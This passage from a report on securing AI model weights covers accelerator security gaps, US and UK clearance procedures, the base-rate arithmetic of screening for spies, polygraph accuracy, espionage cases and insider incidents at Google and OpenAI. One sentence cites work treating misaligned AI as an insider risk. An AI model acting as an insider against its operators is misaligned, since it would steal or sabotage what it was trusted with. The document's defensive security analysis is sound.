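| Keys | Hardware security modules | Key storage in every accelerator that the host can't reach |
| Tamper protection | Seals, and tamper-responding cases for small devices | Protection for an accelerator's cores and memory |
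| Signed code | Signed firmware, and merged programs as a partial defence | Accelerators that check every program without relying on the host |
| Outgoing data | Rate limits and data diodes | An agreed rate, and a practical way to train across sites |
| Links between sites | Network encryptors from several suppliers | Proof that they can withstand a state |
| Emissions | Shielded enclosures | Accelerators that leak less |
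| Memory isolation | Enclaves that depend on the host processor | Accelerators that control access to their own memory |

Thiergart and colleagues say only that new chip features take "years". Buyers have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip, well before tapeout, which is when the finished design goes to the factory. After tapeout, the manufacturer can fix firmware but can't add missing circuits. Secure buildings also need years of planning, and IAPS notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

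The SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months is realistic only if companies already have suitable chips and buildings, so they would have to pay for both before knowing whether they need them. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

RAND is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. It wrote in August 2026 that companies could build them to SL5 with proven technology if they accept limited connections, fixed software and strict limits on physical access. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of leading models and defend them against the most capable states. This is compatible with RAND's view, because RAND's design gives up full use of the models. Nevo also recommends starting with small prototypes that run models but don't train them, and expects full-scale facilities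 to cost tens of billions of dollars.

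## How a security clearance is granted and kept

Even with the best chips available, the operator of an AI data centre has to trust the technicians who open its servers. Governments have had the same problem for decades with people who handle their secrets, and they use security clearances to manage it. A clearance is a formal decision to allow a person access to classified information, which is information a government has marked as harmful to national security if leaked.

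Suppose a technician in Virginia is about to start replacing failed accelerators in a data centre that a cloud company runs for the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). The department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also serves much of the rest of the government, will do most of her vetting. DCSA conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by GAO, Congress's auditor. It also makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to its own *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

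### The sponsor and the level

The technician's employer has to request her clearance, because she can't apply for one herself. It can do so only because it has a contract that involves classified information. The company also needs a facility clearance, which it can get only once its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme all hold personal clearances.

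The contract determines which clearance level the technician needs. Secret covers information whose disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret covers information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. She needs a clearance if her work gives her access to machines that process classified information, even if she never reads any of it.

The government also grades posts, including those that involve no classified information, by the harm their holders could do. A reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, is reducing the investigation tiers from five to three. According to GAO, the low tier is for low-risk posts and building passes, the moderate tier includes Secret clearances, and the high tier includes Top Secret clearances.

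### The questionnaire and the investigation

The technician fills in the SF-86, a form of more than 100 pages. She has to list where she has lived and worked over the past ten years, give details of her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests and drug use, and name people who know her well. Lying on the form is a crime. DCSA is gradually replacing the SF-86 with a simpler questionnaire, but collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June 2026.

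DCSA then checks her answers. For a Secret clearance, it mainly searches police, FBI, credit and other records. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know her, such as colleagues and neighbours.

DCSA's (2025) prices for the year beginning October 2026 show how different the two investigations are. A standard Top Secret investigation costs $5,890 and a Secret one $455. A separately ordered interview with one of the applicant's contacts costs $424, so a Secret investigation can hardly include many such interviews. If something in a Secret case requires an interview with the applicant, DCSA charges another $1,056. If the applicant reports foreign ties, the Defense Department also pays $74 for an automatic foreign-risk screening.

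An applicant may start work long before the investigation ends. About 80% of people in vetting can start on a preliminary decision, which relies on the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, gives this estimate in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The estimate is rough because only about half of the agencies had sent in data. DCSA also made about 91,200 interim decisions for contractors in the 2025 fiscal year. An interim clearance can give someone access to classified information while investigators are still checking their past.

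The quick checks are weak against foreign agents because they screen for a bad record, and a foreign service would probably choose somebody without one.

### The decision

An official called an adjudicator weighs the results under SEAD-4, a 2017 directive with 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

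Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Suppose the technician has fallen behind on a $30,000 debt. This is a concern because it could tempt her to sell secrets and may show poor self-control. The adjudicator will worry less if the debt came from an illness or a divorce and she has since kept to a repayment plan. Hiding the debt on the form would raise a separate concern about her honesty. A brother who works for a foreign government can count against her even if she has done nothing wrong, because somebody could use him to put pressure on her.

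The adjudicator is supposed to consider her life as a whole, and to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Simple cases may not be reviewed manually. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), 39 agencies now use a service that automates these decisions.

At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which officials and contractors discuss these rules, the head of the Defense Department's appeals office reported that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This figure is a poor measure of how strict the standards are, because it leaves out people who expected to fail and so never applied.

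Before the department can refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, it has to give her a written statement of reasons, and she can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Lawyers at the appeals office check the statement first. Over the previous year they reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

### Access and continuous vetting

The clearance only makes the technician eligible for access. Before she can see any particular secret, someone responsible for the information must also decide that she needs it for her work, a principle known as need to know. In a data centre, this should mean she gets keys only to the racks she services.

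Until recently, investigators would have reinvestigated her about every five years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. Its computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout her employment and send an alert if something new turns up, such as an arrest. The service costs the Defense Department $94.80 per person per year. She must also report certain events herself, including foreign travel and some foreign contacts, under a directive that the Department of Defense (2020) wrote into its rules for contractors.

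An alert is useful only if somebody follows it up. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, took 13 days on average to review them, and rated 92% of them low-risk.

DCSA has not published comparable figures for its own alerts, and contractors complained in September 2026 that they had no reliable estimate of how long one takes to resolve. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that some people with unresolved cases continue in trusted positions but have trouble moving to another project. This is awkward for a data centre, because a technician under investigation may keep her keys while an innocent colleague with an unresolved case can't transfer. The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing risk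 as "poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

### Agencies that do their own vetting

According to GAO, about two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence agencies, carry out their own investigations. If the technician moved to a project for the CIA, the agency could investigate her itself and would make its own decision about her clearance.

The CIA and the National Security Agency normally require a polygraph test, though the Defense Department usually doesn't for a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The machine records the person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. A counterintelligence polygraph covers spying, sabotage, leaks and secret foreign contacts. A full-scope polygraph also covers crimes, drug use and lies on the questionnaire. Scientists have long disputed how well the test detects lies.

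### The British system

United Kingdom Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, does most vetting in the UK. The intelligence agencies vet their own staff. As in the US, an individual can't apply without a sponsor. The two main levels are the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV).

| Level | Access | Main checks | Usual investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Secret | Questionnaire and records; interview if a problem appears | DCSA |
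| US Top Secret | Top Secret | Also interviews with the applicant and people who know them | DCSA, or an intelligence agency for its own staff |
| UK Security Check | Regular access to Secret, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | Questionnaire; criminal, credit and MI5 records | United Kingdom Security Vetting |
| UK Developed Vetting | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret | Also a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | United Kingdom Security Vetting, or an intelligence agency for its own staff |

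A British technician who occasionally worked on Top Secret machines under supervision might therefore need only a Security Check, which is cheaper than Developed Vetting. The British government doesn't use polygraphs for this kind of vetting and is more flexible about nationality. Foreign nationals can pass a Security Check, although officials normally expect about five years' residence in the UK, and about ten for Developed Vetting, because a shorter history is difficult to check.

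### Time, cost and backlog

DCSA presented its latest figures for contractors in September 2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs. The times are averages in days for first-time clearances. The prices are what the Defense Department pays DCSA for the investigation and the decision.

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 | $735 |
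| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 | $6,240 |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA worked through much of its investigation backlog in 2025, which sent many finished cases to the adjudicators. By March 2026, the adjudicators had a backlog of about 12,000 cases.

Earlier figures look better partly because DCSA used to leave out the slowest 10% of cases. With those cases excluded, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in late 2025. Government-wide averages are lower still, at 148 days for high-risk posts and 85 for moderate-risk ones in early 2026, against targets of 75 and 40. These averages include large numbers of military recruits, so they are a poor guide to how long a data centre contractor will wait.

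The number of investigations waiting at DCSA fell from 259,000 in late 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by midyear. The Performance Accountability Council's supplement gives the midyear figure as over 152,000, without explaining the difference. Continuous vetting caused part of the rise, as alerts that needed an investigator's attention increased from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter.

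All these statistics may be unreliable. GAO checked 305 of the figures the government used to oversee clearances in 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Much of the data reported to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO they have since corrected the main error.

DCSA counted about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting in the 2025 fiscal year. This is the closest recent figure to a total for cleared people, though some of those counted hold posts that need no clearance. About a quarter are contractors. ClearanceJobs reports 984,000 contractors and Jamison reports 948,000, so one of them probably swapped two digits.

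At these prices, Top Secret clearances for 200 people at an AI data centre would cost about $1.25 million, plus $19,000 a year for continuous vetting. Money is not the main obstacle, because this is very little compared with the cost of the building and its chips, and the government normally pays for contractors' clearances.

### Why an AI company can't order clearances for its staff

An AI company cannot have DCSA vet all its technicians simply to protect its weights. Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, a company "cannot apply for its own" facility clearance. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and it must need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A cloud company with a classified contract could therefore sponsor the firm that runs its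 building, but only if that firm's work on the contract requires such access. Contractors must also limit their clearance requests to the minimum needed and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees.

The company must be organised and located in the United States, and free of foreign ownership or influence that the government considers too risky. An AI company with large foreign investors might have to limit those investors' control before it can be cleared. DCSA aims to finish most company clearances and foreign ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the documents. Approving the building takes much longer, and contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting a facility for classified work still takes 12 to 18 months.

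A new Top Secret clearance alone takes eight months on average, longer than the SL5 Task Force's six-month goal. Companies would have to start vetting well in advance, and they can't use the government's system to do it without a classified contract.

Only American citizens can get a clearance, though a Limited Access Authorization can give a foreigner access up to the Secret level. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization covers one programme or project and ends when the work does. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* says it is for people with rare or urgently needed skills, and that the government generally has to show that nobody with a clearance is available. A foreign researcher with unusual knowledge of AI hardware might qualify, but a foreign rack technician almost certainly wouldn't.

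Many of the people who build advanced AI in America are not citizens. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a LawAI report on how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, found that the citizenship requirement for clearances excludes a significant share of them. It adds that the standards on past drug use may deter others, especially in Silicon Valley. An AI company that required clearances for everyone near its weights could lose some of the engineers who know the systems best.

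A clearance is permission to see classified information, but most model weights are unclassified company property. Under the current presidential order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money normally don't qualify, however dangerous they are. They could become classified if, for example, an agency had the model trained further on secret documents.

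Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, and the Energy Department has its own procedure in the eCFR for deciding who may see it. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law to require clearances for everyone who handles the most dangerous privately owned model weights.

### Classified clouds

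Some AI models already run in data centres with cleared staff. Amazon opened a cloud region for the CIA in 2014 and now has regions for Secret and Top Secret work. Microsoft has equivalents, and Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud services. These regions have no connection to the internet. They run much of the same software as the companies' public clouds, but on separate hardware, and American citizens with clearances operate them.

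In 2024, Microsoft began offering a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the American government, partly in its Secret and Top Secret regions. It planned to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, so cleared staff may soon run data centres on the scale that leading AI companies use.

Smaller organisations may be able to share cleared facilities. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building their own. An AI start-up with a classified contract could benefit, but it would still need a sponsor.

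A classified cloud protects only the copy of a model inside it. If the developer also serves the model to the public, other copies of the weights are in ordinary data centres, where the technicians may have had no government vetting. A foreign intelligence service could approach those technicians instead of the cleared staff.

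## What vetting detects and what it misses

Background investigators can find debts, arrests and lies on a questionnaire. Spies are much harder to find, because they hide what they do and there are very few of them. Even a fairly accurate test for spies would wrongly flag many honest people.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council, part of the US National Academies, assumed that everyone takes a polygraph test that catches 80% of spies. By its figures, the same test would also fail about 16% of honest employees:

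spies who fail = 10 × 0.80 = 8

honest employees who fail = 9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598

Therefore, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail the test, or about 1 in 200, are spies. Honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so a modest error rate among them produces far more failures than there are spies.

The general formula is:

chance that a flagged person is a spy = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If 0.1% of employees are spies, and a test catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 16% of honest employees, then about 0.5% of the people it flags are spies. The same calculation works for any check, including a credit search or a manager's hunch.

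Examiners can raise the threshold so that only a stronger reaction counts as a failure. This protects honest employees but also lets most spies through.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees flagged for each spy caught | About 200 | About 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

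With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. Passing is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since any employee had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one before the test.

Doctors often deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council found that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph, so somebody has to investigate each person who fails. If a second test of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the number of honest people who fail from 1,598 to about 256, but it would probably also clear one or two of the eight spies.

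The base rate matters more than the accuracy of the test. The National Research Council illustrates this with a fairly weak polygraph test. If half the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If 1 in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4% of those who fail are guilty.

Suppose an AI data centre employs 200 people. If the rate of spies is 1 in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that the staff includes none, but the test with the low threshold would flag about 32 people. The test does better if a foreign state has made a serious effort to place people there. With four spies among the 200, it would catch about three and flag 31 honest employees, so about 1 in 11 of those flagged would be a spy. Intensive screening therefore makes more sense for the few jobs a foreign intelligence service would most like to fill than for the whole staff, although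 nobody knows the real base rate in either case.

### How well polygraphs work

The test in the National Research Council's example is more accurate than real ones. Its accuracy index is 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen honest person. The council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results. Under the council's simple model, a test with that accuracy would have to flag about 2,500 honest employees to catch the same eight spies.

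Accuracy in real screening is probably lower still. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically staged crimes. A volunteer in such a study knows whether they committed the staged crime, but an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may remember a careless remark and react strongly even when answering honestly. Volunteers also have less to lose than employees, who could lose their careers. The council found only one field study that dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

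Polygraphs record reactions that change with fear as well as with lying, and trained people can change them on purpose. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Her case doesn't prove that the practice worked, because a test with a high threshold for flagging deception would probably have passed her anyway.

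American agencies seem to have used high thresholds for failing a polygraph test. In one set of 8,784 counterintelligence tests by the Defense Department, only 290 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or revealed something of substance. After the FBI discovered that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, had spied for Moscow, it tested about 700 employees and had unresolved results for fewer than 1%. The National Research Council thought Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests over 15 years of spying. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening.

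The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In 2019, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the council's report. They found that its quality had hardly improved and that the council's main conclusions still held.

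Polygraphs may still be useful for getting people to confess. An examinee who believes the machine works may admit to something no investigator would have found. The same belief can mislead managers. The council met many security officials who thought that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion.

### People who spied after being cleared

The Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radio operator who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. In a study for the centre, Herbig examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. When they began offending, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Those without clearances included accomplices of people with access, and others who passed on unclassified information or broke export laws.

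*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material, all arrested between late 1985 and 2017. For 74 of them, it found no evidence that they had chosen their jobs in order to steal. Even a perfect investigation at hiring would therefore probably have found no plan to steal in most of these cases.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Jaros and colleagues used only public sources, which don't always reveal when someone first thought of stealing. Montes is a clear exception, since Cuba recruited and trained her before her career in intelligence. But the difference between 74 and 9 is probably too large for missing information to explain fully.

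Jaros and colleagues also looked at what happened before the arrests:

| Before the arrest | People, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour | 32 |
| Someone reported it | 23 |
| The person told a friend, colleague or other outsider what they were doing | 21 |
| A setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to the decision | 20 |
| A problem in a marriage or relationship contributed | 8 |

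The official guidelines for granting clearances were less helpful as warning signs. All 83 people had broken the guideline on handling protected information, but usually by committing the crime itself. Money was a motive for 40, but only 21 had the financial problems the guidelines describe. Jaros and colleagues conclude that these people were more often greedy than in debt. Only 12 had relevant alcohol problems, and only 12 had relevant drug problems.

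None of these figures can predict who will become a spy, because the study has no comparison group of honest employees. About 24% of the offenders had a setback at work that contributed to their decision to spy. If 5% of honest employees have a similar setback, and 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, the formula gives an employee with such a setback about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. That is a poor reason to dismiss anyone. It better supports treating people decently when disciplining them and removing the access of those who leave, both of which Jaros and colleagues recommend.

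Many of the people who were eventually caught had been active for years. Jaros and colleagues could work out the length of 79 careers, and 11 of them lasted more than a decade. Herbig's figures go back further:

| Began spying | Caught before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
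| 1990–2015 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

The decline in long espionage careers, which Herbig calls "heartening", may be partly an illusion. Someone who started spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, and the table omits anyone who started in 1995 and is still undetected.

How people got material out also matters for AI companies. Jaros and colleagues identified the method in 45 cases. Seventeen people used a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid material in their clothes or elsewhere on their bodies. Ten memorised information, and a thief could memorise a clever training method in the same way. Over two decades, the government contractor Harold Martin allegedly took 50 terabytes of data, which is many times the size of a leading model's weights, and kept it in his home, car and shed.

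### Ames, Snowden and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He identified people secretly working for the United States, and Moscow executed at least ten of them. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. When he asked his Soviet contacts how to prepare for the first, they advised him to sleep well, relax and be friendly to the examiner. His bank records were much better evidence than the polygraph, but the CIA was slow to investigate his finances. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994.

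Edward Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance when he joined the CIA in 2006. He later worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) through outside contractors, partly as a systems administrator. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists him with Hanssen and Montes as an example of an insider with authorised access. In 2013 he gave journalists a large number of documents about American surveillance, which he said the public had a right to know about. The House of Representatives' intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, and that he began downloading them in bulk about two weeks after a reprimand over an argument with managers.

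Snowden's last reinvestigation was in 2011, before he began downloading files in bulk, so it could not have uncovered the downloads. Administrators also copy and move files as part of their work, so a large transfer by one of them looks less suspicious than the same transfer by an analyst. Administrators and engineers at an AI company have similar freedom to copy and move files. Jaros and colleagues' study does not include Snowden because it counts only people who have been arrested and convicted.

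Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021, at age 19, and the next year began posting classified information on the chat service Discord. In September 2022, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence that he didn't need for his work. His superiors told him to stop, warned him again in October, and learned in January 2023 that he was still reading such material. He kept his access until the FBI arrested him in April.

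The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit had deliberately withheld the full story from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Teixeira's colleagues had noticed the problem months before his arrest, whereas many polygraph examiners failed to detect the spies they tested. The failure in his case came later, when nobody with the full facts took away his access.

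### What continuous vetting finds

Continuous vetting can reveal an arrest soon after it happens instead of years later, but the official figures don't show how many alerts exposed a spy or a leaker. In one quarter, the Department of Homeland Security rated 92% of alerts as low-risk, which still left about 40,000 for a closer look. The arrest or debt behind these alerts is usually real, so they aren't false in the same way as a failed polygraph, but most people with an arrest or a debt don't intend to betray anyone.

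Because spies are rare, even an alert with a low false alarm rate could flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the 4.18 million people under DCSA's continuous vetting is a spy, and that an automatic check catches half the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 209 spies and flag nearly 42,000 innocent people, or 200 for each spy. That ratio is the same as in the polygraph example, despite a far lower false alarm rate, because spies are assumed to be rarer here.

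Record checks also find only what is in the records they search. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. He was required to report his foreign contacts, but according to Herbig, he changed her name on the form to a masculine version. An automated search of police and credit databases would have had nothing to compare this with. The warnings about Teixeira were in memos within his unit, which an automated search of outside databases wouldn't have found.

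The government's other measures of vetting are mostly about speed, which is much easier to measure than what investigators missed. GAO put the clearance system on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because there were no measures of the quality of investigations. It has also found many of the government's clearance figures unreliable.

Rewarding speed without checking quality can weaken vetting. USIS, the private company that carried out Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation, was paid for each case it completed. The Justice Department later accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without a proper review. The accusation covered the company's work in general and doesn't show that a better investigation would have stopped Snowden.

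The lack of evidence goes beyond clearances. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, write that many practices for managing insiders have limited evidence that they work. They consider the field immature and somewhat neglected compared with cybersecurity.

### Whether vetting keeps spies out

Vetting can be worthwhile even if it never catches a spy. People with false identities, serious criminal records or large unexplained debts may not apply for a job that requires a long questionnaire and a records check, and others apply and fail. This would make it harder for a criminal gang or foreign intelligence service to place someone in an AI data centre quickly, because it would need a person with a clean and believable history. A state can probably find one, but this takes time and the supply of such people is limited.

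The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some people too, but it was struck by how little scientific evidence there was about what produces deterrence. Deterrence works best if people don't know how lenient the test is, and it would weaken considerably if everybody learned that almost nobody fails.

The number of spies caught doesn't show how many others vetting turned away or deterred, or how many remain undetected. An agency that finds ten spies among its cleared employees might have kept out a hundred others through vetting, or none, and it might still employ fifty more that nobody has found.

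The historical record has the same problem. In Herbig's study, only 37 of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015 held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year in a system that covers millions of people. That could mean that vetting is excellent, that very few people want to spy, or that most spies are never caught. For leaks, there is some evidence for the third explanation. Herbig reports that agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but none of these cases led to an indictment.

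The share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18% among those who began before 1980 to 43% among those who began after 1989. Herbig's explanation is that the authorities now prosecute a wider range of offences as espionage, including many that don't require a clearance. The rise therefore may not mean that vetting has become better at stopping spies from getting cleared.

A proper test of vetting would compare vetted employees with similar unvetted people, but no government is likely to put unvetted people in Top Secret posts. Agencies could more easily test parts of the process, for example by having two teams independently investigate the same applicants and seeing how often one team finds a serious problem that the other missed.

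The case for basic vetting is still strong. A Secret clearance costs $735, which is very little compared with the value of what a technician could steal or damage, and vetting checks people's identities before they get access to a server room. There is much weaker evidence that people who pass need less supervision afterwards.

### Wrong refusals and bias

False alarms harm both the people accused and the organisations that need them. The National Research Council cites an official commission on FBI security, which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The affected officers were in practice suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". In 1988, Congress banned most private employers, but not government agencies, from using polygraphs. Before then, wrongly failed tests harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year, according to Senate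 testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

Clearance decisions made without a polygraph can also be wrong. The Defense Department's lawyers recently rejected about 9% of the draft refusals they reviewed. Their review can't help people who lose a job offer during a long delay, or who never apply because they fear a humiliating investigation.

A mistake does more harm when the person is hard to replace. The council contrasts a nuclear physicist with an airport baggage screener. An AI company could find another guard fairly quickly, but might spend a year looking for an engineer who understands its accelerators. It may therefore want to take more time to investigate an unclear result for the engineer, even though the engineer could do far more damage than the guard.

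The evidence on polygraph bias is more limited. The National Research Council found some evidence that honest people may react to a polygraph in ways that look like lying if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that the examiner suspects them. Suspicion of a group could therefore produce reactions that seem to confirm it. The council was uncertain whether real tests treat ethnic groups differently.

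Foreign ties are a harder question because they are sometimes relevant. In Jaros and colleagues' study, 40 offenders were born American citizens, 17 were naturalised, and the origins of the other 26 are unknown. Naturalised citizens were therefore 30% of the known cases, but they are less than a tenth of the American population. The comparison is rough because news reports may mention a foreign birth more readily than an American one, foreign services often approach emigrants, and investigators may watch emigrants more closely.

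Even a real difference in risk would not justify treating foreign-born employees as suspects. If their risk were ten times the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example, 99 out of 100 would still be loyal. An employer that excluded them all would also keep most spies. Secrecy News' *The Changing Face* reports that 65% of American spies were native-born, citing a 2008 study by Herbig.

Adjudicators are supposed to judge a person's foreign ties and not their origin, but the two overlap. An engineer with parents in China has more to explain than one with parents in Ohio, however loyal both are, and may wait longer for a decision. This would affect AI companies more than most employers because many of their engineers are foreign-born.

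## Vetting staff at AI companies and commercial data centres

Most AI companies have to vet their own staff because they can't get government clearances for them without a classified contract. Two criminal cases have shaped the debate about how thorough this vetting should be. Both concern engineers who had already been hired, and neither is known to involve model weights.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

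Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains its AI models. According to the indictment, as described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 500 within a year. CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* adds that the head of a Beijing company offered him over $14,000 a month in June 2022. Between October 2022 and March 2023 he was in China working for a Chinese company, while a colleague regularly scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were there. He also founded a start-up. Prosecutors said he disclosed neither role to Google, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*.

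Google noticed the theft in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, because Ding transferred another batch of files while he was in China. Less than a week after Google asked him about it, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the known thefts and the job offer came about three years later. Later checks would have had more evidence to find, because Ding presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing and worked abroad for months without Google's knowledge. A search for outside jobs, or a comparison of his badge record with his login locations, might have exposed him earlier. Google eventually caught him by monitoring file transfers.

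On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the recorder was hidden in toilet paper and had been there for about two days, and people often discussed confidential research and product plans in the room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested an engineer, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in his bag.

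He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, and the allegations have not yet been tested in court. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the complaint doesn't establish that the Saudi government had any role.

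The Indian Express reports, citing a court filing, that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with the engineer and wanted to hire him for an AI business about to start in Saudi Arabia. If that contact began before OpenAI hired him, a questionnaire about foreign ties could have revealed it, provided he answered honestly. If it began later, only a duty to report new contacts or a second round of checks could have. Even if discovered, the contact would have justified little more than further questions. Many AI engineers get job offers from abroad, and because spies are rare, nearly all of those engineers are innocent.

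### The SL5 Standard's private clearance

The SL5 Standard contains a private substitute for government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to give every position one of five sensitivity levels based on its access, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the model weights. The company would review each position's level every year.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, it also interviews the employee and people who know them.

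| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86; periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86; closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and accepting two-person approval |
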